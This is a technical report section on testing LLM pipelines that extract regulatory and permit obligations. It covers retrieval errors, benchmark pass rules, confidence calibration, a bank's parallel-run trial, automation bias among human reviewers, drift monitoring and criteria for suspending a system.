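The most useful result for tracking amendments is that text similarity did not reliably show whether EPA had merely edited an obligation or changed its substance. The researchers read 150 pairs and asked whether a regulated party would have to behave differently. When the software classified a change as editorial, the human readers agreed only 17% to 20% of the time. Text similarity can miss a new deadline because it barely alters the wording, the same weakness it has in checking quotations.

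When the software required an obligation to stay in the same section, the share it classed as substantively modified rose from 27.4% to 61.8%, because EPA often renumbers provisions that it otherwise keeps. A company tracking amendments should match obligations even when their section numbers change, then compare the party, action, limit, conditions and deadline one by one.

### Screening incidents at two coke plants

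Jurkevicius and Hsu tested their screening system on 74 incidents that the two Dutch coke plants reported in March 2025. For each incident, the system assembles a paragraph on the wind, air quality and residents' complaints. It then searches the permit conditions and gives the best matches to GPT-5.1, which writes a report citing the conditions that may apply.

They compared four ways of searching:

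| Search method | Conditions supplied | Reports citing the other plant's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning, with a small search model | 3 | 29.7% |
| Similarity of meaning and shared keywords, with a larger search model | 8 | 58.1% |
| The same, with another model re-ranking the results | 8 | 47.3% |
| The same, with the other plant's conditions moved to the bottom | 8 | 0% |

The two plants' conditions use much of the same vocabulary, so similarity is a poor guide to which plant a condition covers. The difference in language probably made matching even harder. The incident paragraphs were in English and the permit in Dutch, so the keyword search could match little beyond codes, chemical symbols and Dutch event types.

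The fall from 58.1% to 0% shows that labelling each condition by plant works. It is still unknown how often the reports relied on the condition that actually applied, because Jurkevicius and Hsu used the same labels to sort the conditions and to score the reports, and they found no public record of which incidents inspectors considered worth investigating.

Their automatic measures suggest that problems remained even with the best search method. An LLM evaluator found support in the retrieved conditions for only about 65% of the claims in the legal parts of those reports. A broader score for factual support stayed between 0.79 and 0.83 for all four methods, even though the rate of citations to the wrong plant's rules ranged from 0% to 58.1%. That score compares a report with whatever the search returned, so a report can score well while relying on the wrong plant's rules.

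Three of the 42 conditions were also too long for the search model, which ignored the text after its limit, so the search could miss an exception at the end of a long condition. With so few conditions, a simpler design would be to remove the other plant's conditions and give GPT-5.1 all the rest, but Jurkevicius and Hsu didn't test this.

The researchers did test the effect of removing one kind of evidence. GPT-5.1 wrote each report three times per setting, and an LLM judge scored the reports out of 12. Overlap measures how similar the cited conditions were to those in the original reports, where 1 means identical. Repeated runs with nothing removed had an overlap of 0.84.

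| Evidence removed | Judge's score | Overlap | Most common recommendation for the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.27 | 0.84 | Inconclusive |
| Air quality | 9.89 | 0.81 | Investigate |
| Weather | 11.54 | 0.81 | Inconclusive |
| Complaints | 11.26 | 0.82 | Inconclusive |

Air quality data appear to matter most, but the scoring exaggerates the effect. The judge gives reports higher scores for using air readings and for explaining the readings' limits, so removing the readings almost guarantees a lower score. The cited conditions could change little because the model received the same retrieved conditions every time. Without air data, the recommendation changed to "investigate" in two of three runs, but three runs are too few to establish a pattern.

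Jurkevicius and Hsu suggest that complaints had no effect because permits don't regulate them. A simpler explanation is that only 10 of the 74 incidents had a matching complaint, so removing complaints left most reports with almost the same evidence.

Even a perfect search wouldn't let the system establish a breach, because the permit limits pollution in the chimney, in mg/Nm³, while the public monitors measure outdoor air, in µg/m³, up to 4.2 km away. Converting the units doesn't make the readings comparable, because the wind has diluted the gas and other sources have added to it. The system can help an inspector decide where to look, but only measurements from the chimney can show whether the plant broke its permit.

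### Enforcement cases in China

*WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (July 2026) contains 2,521 test items across 14 tasks, from screening complaints to choosing penalties. In the task closest to structured extraction, a model receives inspection records, descriptions of photographs, laboratory reports and interviews, and must list the facts that prove a violation and name the source of each.

An LLM judge passes an answer if it meets three conditions:

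- It covers at least 80% of the evidence points on the reference list, including who was responsible, what they did and which required measures they failed to take.
- The facts and their sources match the reference list.
- It contains no obvious errors, such as irrelevant evidence or a serious distortion.

GPT-5.5 passed 97.3% of these items, which is consistent with recall anywhere from about 78% to nearly 100%. Recall would be about 78% if every passing answer covered exactly 80% of the points and every failing answer covered none.

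The 80% rule is defensible for an enforcement case, where several pieces of evidence often prove the same fact. If a laboratory report and an interview both establish that a farm discharged untreated wastewater, the case may still succeed without one of them. Permit conditions rarely overlap like this. For a permit with 50 conditions, a list missing ten would meet the same threshold, but a compliance officer who has to certify the company's compliance with each condition could not accept it.

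Requiring certain core points is a better model for compliance work. A company could list the items that the pipeline must never miss, such as emission limits, reporting deadlines and spill notifications, and fail any run that omits one. It should report recall for the remaining duties instead of a pass rate.

The tasks are also hard to compare because their pass rules differ. In another task, the model must sort evidence into valid and contradictory items. For example, an official sample from a farm's outlet contained 0.87 mg/L of phosphate, while the farm's own monitor, whose probe was about three metres downstream, averaged 0.31 mg/L. An answer passes only if it identifies every item correctly and explains each contradiction. GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 26.4%, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, had a pass rate of 32.4%.

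*WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* attributes this gap to weak reasoning across several pieces of evidence. That is plausible, but the stricter rule must account for some of it. If a model handled each of ten items correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would meet an 80% threshold in about 93% of cases but get all ten right in only 35%.

More reasoning often made evidence extraction worse. DeepSeek V4-Pro's pass rate fell from 85.2% to 72.0% with its thinking mode on, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B's fell from 64.8% to 16.5%. In one example, the smaller model analysed the violation instead of just copying evidence, and added details that the sources didn't support. Extraction is therefore worth testing both with and without extended reasoning.

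The benchmark also tests whether models follow a changed law. Each model judged the same case under the original provision and then under an altered one, and had to get both right. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 85.9% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 76.9%, even though the prompt always contained the relevant text. Newer models may do better, but supplying the amended rule didn't guarantee that these models would apply it.

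### Use by government agencies

There is some evidence that US agencies have tried language models in environmental reviews, but it provides little information about extracting duties from permits. The main example is PermitAI, a project at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. It supports reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. Slides from the Department of Energy describe tools that search past reviews, sort public comments and help draft new documents.

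In August 2025, three of the tools were in beta testing with users at several agencies, according to Route Fifty's *How a national lab is using data and AI* (2025). Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has also worked with OpenAI on DraftNEPABench, a test of how well coding agents draft parts of these reviews, according to its announcement, *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026).

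In its slides, the Department of Energy credits PermitAI with efficiency gains of "up to 50%" for federal experts. That figure is a maximum rather than a typical gain, and saving time is not evidence of accuracy. A tool could halve the time it takes to sort comments and still put an important objection in the wrong group. Beta tests also don't establish that a tool finds every condition in a permit.

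The Northern Alaska Environmental Center, an advocacy group, notes in *AI Is Entering Federal Permitting* that PermitAI doesn't determine whether a project complies with all the relevant laws. It also warns that tools relying on old reviews may repeat their outdated assumptions and weak protections. This warning is a stronger objection to drafting than to extraction, because a drafting tool can copy a weak condition into a new project, whereas an extraction pipeline has to record the condition as the regulator wrote it.

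## Human review, parallel running and changes after launch

Even a pipeline that passes its acceptance test will produce some wrong records, and checking every record by hand uses up much of the time the pipeline saves. A company therefore has to decide which records people should check and find out whether those checks catch the errors.

### Which records go to a person

A routing rule can send a record to a reviewer for any of these reasons:

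- **Confidence.** The pipeline's confidence score for the record is below a threshold.
- **Consequence.** An error would be expensive, as with an emission limit or a spill notification.
- **Complexity.** The source is hard to interpret, for instance because the duty depends on several other provisions.

Under this rule, a person reviews a spill notification even if the pipeline is 99% confident in it. The confidence threshold for skipping review can also depend on the consequences of an error. In the prototype in *Agentic AI for Child Welfare Intake and Early Risk Identification*, the threshold for reading a case rises from 0.60 for low-risk cases to 0.90 for critical ones. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has validated them. A company can derive its own thresholds from the consequences of each kind of error.

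Two quantities describe any confidence threshold t. Coverage is the share of records the pipeline accepts without review, and selective risk is the error rate among them. If c is a record's confidence score:

Coverage(t) = P(c ≥ t)

Selective risk(t) = P(error | c ≥ t)

Suppose a pipeline extracts 1,000 values, of which 60 are wrong. Raising the threshold sends more work to people and lets fewer errors through:

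| Threshold | Accepted without review | Wrong among those | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 60 | 100% | 6.0% |
| 0.70 | 900 | 33 | 90% | 3.7% |
| 0.85 | 750 | 15 | 75% | 2.0% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 5 | 50% | 1.0% |

A vendor can reach almost any selective risk by accepting very few items, so the figure is useful only alongside the coverage. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends reporting both, along with the rate of critical errors among accepted items. It also recommends choosing the threshold on one set of documents and testing it once on another.

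The two figures must also be consistent with the pipeline's overall accuracy. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) reports that 73.3% of extracted fields were correct overall, and that after the least certain 20% were sent for human review, the other 80% were 99.1% accurate. These results can't both describe the same set of fields, because even if every correct field were in the accepted 80%, accuracy there would be only 91.6% (73.3 / 80).

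Confidence scores apply only to values the pipeline has extracted. A missed obligation has no score, so it won't be sent to a reviewer, whatever the threshold.

### Why a model's own confidence needs calibrating

If a model assigns 95% confidence to 400 values and 340 of them match the reference labels, the team can treat a stated 95% as 85%. This correction, called calibration, can't separate the 60 wrong values from the 340 right ones, because they all have the same score.

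Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, found both problems at the Singapore bank OCBC. They asked two 2026 models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, to extract fields from invoices and advertising orders and state their confidence in each. Correct values received higher confidence scores than wrong ones only 55% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the same question five times and measuring how often the answers agreed did no better, because the models often repeated a wrong answer.

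The team then trained a separate scoring model on other evidence: whether the text is legible, whether the value is where that field usually appears on the page, whether it passes format checks, and whether it matches a second model's answer. The table shows the share of fields each method could accept at a given error target.

| Documents | Model's stated confidence, 10% target | New score, 10% target | New score, 5% target |
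|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 0.1% to 1.6% | 49.4% | 28.1% |
| Synthetic invoices | 0.1% to 7.0% | 72.3% | 68.4% |
| Advertising orders | 0.1% to 2.9% | 70.8% | 41.3% |

A 5% error rate would still be too high for extracting most permit limits, and a stricter target would reduce coverage further. The method also works best on familiar page layouts, so it suits a bank's invoices better than permits from many regulators.

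Setting the acceptance threshold on the same records used to train the confidence score can push the error rate above its target. A common rule accepts as many records as possible while keeping (errors + 1) / (accepted records + 1) within the target on a labelled sample. With 20 errors among 500 accepted records, the result is 21 / 501, or 4.2%. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) tested this rule on shop receipts read by Claude Sonnet 5, with a target error rate of 10%. Training the score and setting the threshold on the same receipts gave 41.6% coverage, but 12.7% of the accepted fields were wrong. Using separate receipts for the two steps reduced coverage to 26.6% and the error rate to 9.2%.

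A rule that meets the error target on average may still miss it for a particular company. In a larger test, the rule accepted 31.8% of fields with an average error rate of 9.6%, but the error rate exceeded 10% in nearly half of the random splits of the data. A method that offers 90% confidence accepted only 6.0% of fields. It counts each receipt as one piece of evidence because errors cluster within receipts.

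Those error rates were probably too high. Three people checked 149 of the accepted fields and found only two errors. The difference arose partly because the automatic scoring had marked some correct values as wrong.

A low average error rate can also hide a high rate in one category. *VERA-8B* (2026) describes a model that looks for audit risks in company filings. The model handled 258 of 310 filings automatically, with five errors (1.94%). All 182 of its automatic "no risk" answers were right, so the five errors were among the other 76 filings, a rate of 6.6%. The calibration evidence was too weak to pass the system's separate test for safe deployment, so the system issued no certificate.

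### ComplianceNLP at a bank

*ComplianceNLP*, published in April 2026, reports one of the more detailed trials of obligation extraction in live work. The system looks for gaps between financial rules and a bank's internal policies, and its method would also suit permits.

The system's fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT model first extracts each obligation and its cross-references. A search step then finds related provisions using a map of 12,847 provisions and their links. Finally, a version of Llama 3 8B, a small 2024 model, compares the obligation with the closest internal policy and labels the result as compliant, a partial gap or a full gap.

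Removing the map of cross-references made the largest difference, lowering F1 for detecting gaps from 87.7 to 83.1. GPT-4o, also from 2024, scored 84.2 with the same basic search but without the map.

The F1 score of 87.7 excludes errors from the first stage, because the test used obligations that experts had extracted. When the system used its own extractions from 150 documents, F1 fell to 83.4. Of the 4.3 points lost, 2.9 came from marking the wrong words as a party, threshold or other item, 1.0 from cross-references and 0.4 from confusing duties with permissions or advice. A company that tests each stage separately could therefore overestimate how well the whole pipeline works.

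Accuracy also depended on how many other provisions an obligation referred to. Grounding here measures how often the sources supported the system's explanations, according to a small checking model:

| Cross-references in the obligation | Grounding accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97.1% |
| 1 | 93.4% |
| 2 | 89.8% |
| 3 or more | 84.6% |

For nested conditions spread over several articles, accuracy was about 79%, based on 38 cases. The bank therefore requires an analyst to review every serious finding that involves three or more cross-references. It also requires review of all documents from Basel III, the international banking rules with the most complex references. Counting cross-references is a good way to choose what analysts review, because software can do it without relying on the model's confidence.

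For live use, the team lowered the system's threshold from 0.6 to 0.45 to miss fewer gaps. Recall for full gaps rose from 79.8% to 91.2%, while precision fell from 83.2% to 72.8%. The team estimates that missed obligations fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per 100-page document and false alerts rose from 1.3 to 3.7 a day. Analysts accepted the extra alerts because a single missed gap damaged their trust in the system.

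The published rule doesn't fit those results. It flags a policy when its similarity to the obligation is below the threshold, so lowering the threshold should produce fewer alerts. A threshold of 0.45 would not flag one of the paper's examples, a partial gap with a score of 0.52. The paper probably misdescribes the rule or the threshold. Anyone copying the design should test whether raising or lowering the threshold increases recall.

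### What the parallel run measured

In a parallel run, the pipeline and the existing manual process handle the same documents, and the company compares the results. The bank did this from October 2025 to January 2026 with 9,847 regulatory updates. The system flagged 1,243 possible gaps and analysts confirmed 1,127, a precision of 90.7%. The manual process found another 47 gaps that the system had missed:

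Recall = 1,127 / (1,127 + 47) = 96.0%

This figure treats the manual process as if it had found everything the system missed. But the system also found 24 confirmed gaps that the manual process had not yet flagged, so people were missing some too. If those 24 are among the 1,127, the results look like this:

| | Manual process found it | Manual process had not flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| System found it | 1,103 | 24 |
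| System missed it | 47 | Unknown |

Capture-recapture estimates the number of gaps both processes missed as 24 × 47 / 1,103, or about one. Including it lowers the system's recall only slightly, to 95.9%. From the same table, the manual process's recall is 1,103 / 1,127, or 97.9%. People therefore seem to have missed slightly fewer gaps than the system in this trial, and using both processes found more gaps than using either alone.

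The estimate of one shared miss is reliable only if people and software miss different things. Of the system's 47 known misses, 23 involved chains of Basel III amendments and 14 involved duties that EU investment rules imply without stating. People find those hard too. If the manual reviewers could also see the system's alerts, their results would overlap even more with the system's.

The recall figure depends heavily on how many of the system's misses the manual process caught:

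| Share of the system's misses that people caught | Total gaps missed by the system | System's recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 47 | 96.0% |
| 90% | 52 | 95.6% |
| 50% | 94 | 92.3% |
| 25% | 188 | 85.7% |

The team tested only 90% and 95% in its sensitivity analysis. An expert could check this better by reading a random sample of updates in which neither process found a gap, concentrating on Basel III amendments.

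The trial also measured recall for gaps rather than obligations. If the system overlooked a duty that the bank's policy already covered, the error didn't count because there was no gap to miss. A factory building a list of duties from scratch would need to count those errors. Three of the 47 missed gaps were critical and 11 were major.

Recall rose from 94.1% in the first month to 97.3% in the fourth, and precision from 88.2% to 92.4%. The share of cases in which analysts overruled the system fell from 11.4% to 6.1%. The system may have improved, but the team acknowledges that the updates may have become easier or the analysts may have adapted to the system. Over the same months, the share of outputs that analysts fully rechecked fell from 78% to 23%. Since precision here means the share of alerts that analysts confirmed, less careful checking would also have raised it.

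During the trial, the system cut analysts' time per update from 47 minutes to about 15, but people still reviewed every output. Monthly costs rose 7%, from $45,000 to $48,200, of which $11,200 was for computing. The team projects savings of 26% and then 55% once people stop reviewing less serious findings, but the trial provides no evidence of how safe that would be.

### Does human review make the system safe?

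Human review helps only if reviewers notice the errors. In the first two weeks at the bank, 34% of analysts accepted outputs without checking them independently. This tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily is called automation bias. The bank began showing confidence scores and ran weekly exercises in which analysts reviewed outputs with planted errors. By the third month, the share of analysts accepting outputs unchecked had fallen to 12%.

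The exercises may well have helped, but the trial had no comparison group, and the analysts were also gaining experience. The figures of 34% and 12% can't be exact shares of the trial's 12 analysts, so they may be shares of decisions.

Experiments with planted errors show how strong automation bias can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary work.

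Reviewing text has similar problems. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to fix the error adequately. If reviewers of a permit pipeline caught only 30% of its errors, 35 of every 50 wrong records would remain after review.

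*Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (August 2026), mentioned earlier, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Four clinicians at Mount Sinai in New York (two residents, a fellow and a medical student) each reviewed records for 20 patients, searching the records themselves for ten and correcting a model's answers for the other ten. The model was MedGemma 3, an open medical model from Google, and the interface highlighted the source passage for each answer.

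| | Manual review | Reviewing the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per patient | 9.4 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Correct values | 142 of 207 (69%) | 185 of 207 (89%) |

The 95% interval for the improvement is 10 to 32 percentage points. The gain was largest for facts scattered across several notes, probably because the manual reviewers had to search for them and could easily stop too early. The typical patient had 279 notes, too many to read in nine minutes.

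But better average accuracy doesn't mean that the clinicians caught the model's errors. On its own, MedGemma averaged 69.3% across 12 facts, including three scored as zero because it found nothing for them. It averaged about 92% on the other nine. The reviewer comparison used a different set of facts, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, a clinician who accepted all the model's answers on those nine facts unchecked would have scored about 92%.

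The interface also gave clinicians no way to see when the model had missed a value. In a compliance calendar, the same gap would leave missed obligations, the most damaging kind of error, outside the review. The reference labels are uncertain too, because a single clinician wrote them.

Comparing the model's raw output with the reviewed version is a better way to measure what the reviewer adds. In *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)*, an AI tool alone was 92.6% accurate on the hardest questions about eye surgery records. With a person checking, accuracy was 95.6%, so review cut errors by about 40%. People working without the tool were 78.9% accurate.

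Reviewers seem to be worse at finding omissions than at catching wrong values. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of collecting 9,341 data items from 63 medical studies. People checking the output of Claude models from 2023 and 2024 reached 91.0% accuracy, against 89.0% for people working without a model. In the checked output, 99.2% of the values were right, but about one in ten of the items it should have contained were still missing. Missed items were the most common error with both methods.

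*Digital Registrar* provides some evidence against strong automation bias among experts. Two pathologists corrected a model's draft labels for cancer reports, then labelled 196 of the cases again without the drafts. If the drafts had biased both pathologists towards the same answers, the two should have agreed less without them, but their agreement barely changed. Comparing each pathologist's unaided answers with the model's drafts would have been a more direct test.

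A second language model, like the LLM judges described earlier, is not a reliable replacement for a human reviewer. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of extracted data and asked a model to check it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates, one of four random passages and none of 40 cells with swapped rows or columns. It also cited page numbers as support for the swapped entries. Newer models may do better, and a team can test its own checker the same way in an afternoon.

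These results support giving reviewers two separate jobs. The first is to check extracted records against highlighted source passages, which is quick and catches many false values. The second is to read a sample of the original documents without seeing what the pipeline extracted, which is slower but can reveal duties the pipeline missed.

### What should trigger a new test

A test result can expire when the law changes, as well as when the pipeline or the type of document does:

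| Change | What to do before relying on the output |
|---|---|
| Amended law or permit | Extract the changed provisions again, along with every record that depends on them |
| New model version | Repeat the full test and set new confidence thresholds |
| New prompt, parser or passage filter | Repeat the full test |
| New type of document, regulator or site | Label and test a fresh sample of it |

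An amended definition can change deadlines in conditions whose own text stays the same, so the pipeline needs to store which definitions each record uses.

Thresholds don't transfer reliably between models. Gurram's method, recalibrated for each model with a 10% error target, accepted 32.6% of fields from Claude Sonnet 5, but 16.7% from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.9% from Qwen2.5-14B on receipts from the same collection. A company that kept its old threshold after changing models could accept far more errors than it intended.

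Performance can also drop when a system moves to a different organisation. *ComplianceNLP* had an F1 of 84.1 on 87 examples from a second bank, compared with 87.7 at the first. Adapting one component with 50 local examples raised the second bank's score to 86.3.

### Detecting a decline

To catch unplanned changes, the bank's system raises an alarm when average confidence falls more than two standard deviations below its recent level. One Basel III amendment contained nested conditions that were rare in the training data, and average confidence on the affected documents fell to 0.62, compared with 0.84 overall. The alarm went off within six hours, and the team retrained the model within 48 hours. Over four months, the team detected three such shifts through confidence scores, changes in the incoming text and analysts' feedback.

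Confidence alarms can't detect errors that the model makes confidently, so a company also needs a fixed set of test documents with reference labels. The pipeline should process these documents again on a schedule and after every change, and the team should compare the results item by item. For example, if the old and new versions each find 192 of 200 obligations, recall is 96% for both, but the new version may have gained six minor notices and lost six emission limits.

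Item-by-item comparison also makes small declines easier to judge. Suppose the new version misses eight obligations that the old one found, and finds two that the old one missed. Only those ten matter to the comparison. If both kinds of change were equally likely, the new version would miss eight or more of the ten about 5% of the time, which is low enough to justify investigating before the update goes live.

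A fixed test set becomes less useful over time, so the company should also test a random sample of recent work. The bank's team plans to audit 5% of low-severity outputs once people stop reviewing them all. Whether that is enough depends on the number of outputs audited rather than the percentage. With 1,000 low-severity outputs a month, the audit would cover 50. If the error rate rose from 1% to 5%, an alarm set to go off at two or more errors in a monthly audit would do so in about 72% of months. At the normal rate of 1%, it would go off falsely in about 9% of months.

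A company could test its reviewers by adding 20 false records to the review queue each month, counting how many they catch, and removing the rest before they reach the calendar. It should also delete some real obligations from the pipeline's list to see whether the reviewers notice. Catching 14 of 20 errors is consistent with a true catch rate from 48% to 85%, so several months of results are more useful than one.

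The company should also confirm that every check is still running. In one of Gurram's datasets, the software skipped the step that tests whether the source supports each value and recorded zeros instead. When Gurram reproduced the fault in an intact dataset, the share of fields the method could accept with a strict guarantee fell from 3.0% to 0.1%. That fault was fairly safe because it sent more fields to human reviewers. A fault that approved everything would reduce their workload, so they might not complain about it.

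### When to suspend the system

The company should decide in advance which events will stop the pipeline, since a team facing a deadline will be tempted to keep it running. Reasonable grounds for suspension include:

- The pipeline misses a duty on the company's list of items it must never miss.
- The pipeline fails its acceptance criterion on the fixed test set or a recent sample.
- A check has stopped working, or the provider has changed the model without notice.
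- The law has changed and the pipeline is still using the old text.

The company can suspend the pipeline for only the affected documents. If the pipeline fails on scanned permits, for example, it can continue with digital ones while people read the scans. If reviewers catch too few planted errors, the company should restore fuller review before it accepts more output. Gurram's threshold rule has a similar safeguard, which sends every field to a person if no threshold meets the error target.

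The company also has to recheck earlier work. If the pipeline passed a test on 1 May and failed on 1 June, any record it produced between those dates could be wrong. The audit trail should show which records the faulty version produced.

People must be available to take over if the system is suspended. At the bank, the manual process cost $45,000 a month in analysts' time, but the final phase of the plan includes only $9,000 a month for analysts, which would pay for about a fifth of the manual work. A company that plans to cut its review staff therefore needs to know who would read the documents during a suspension and how long they could keep up.
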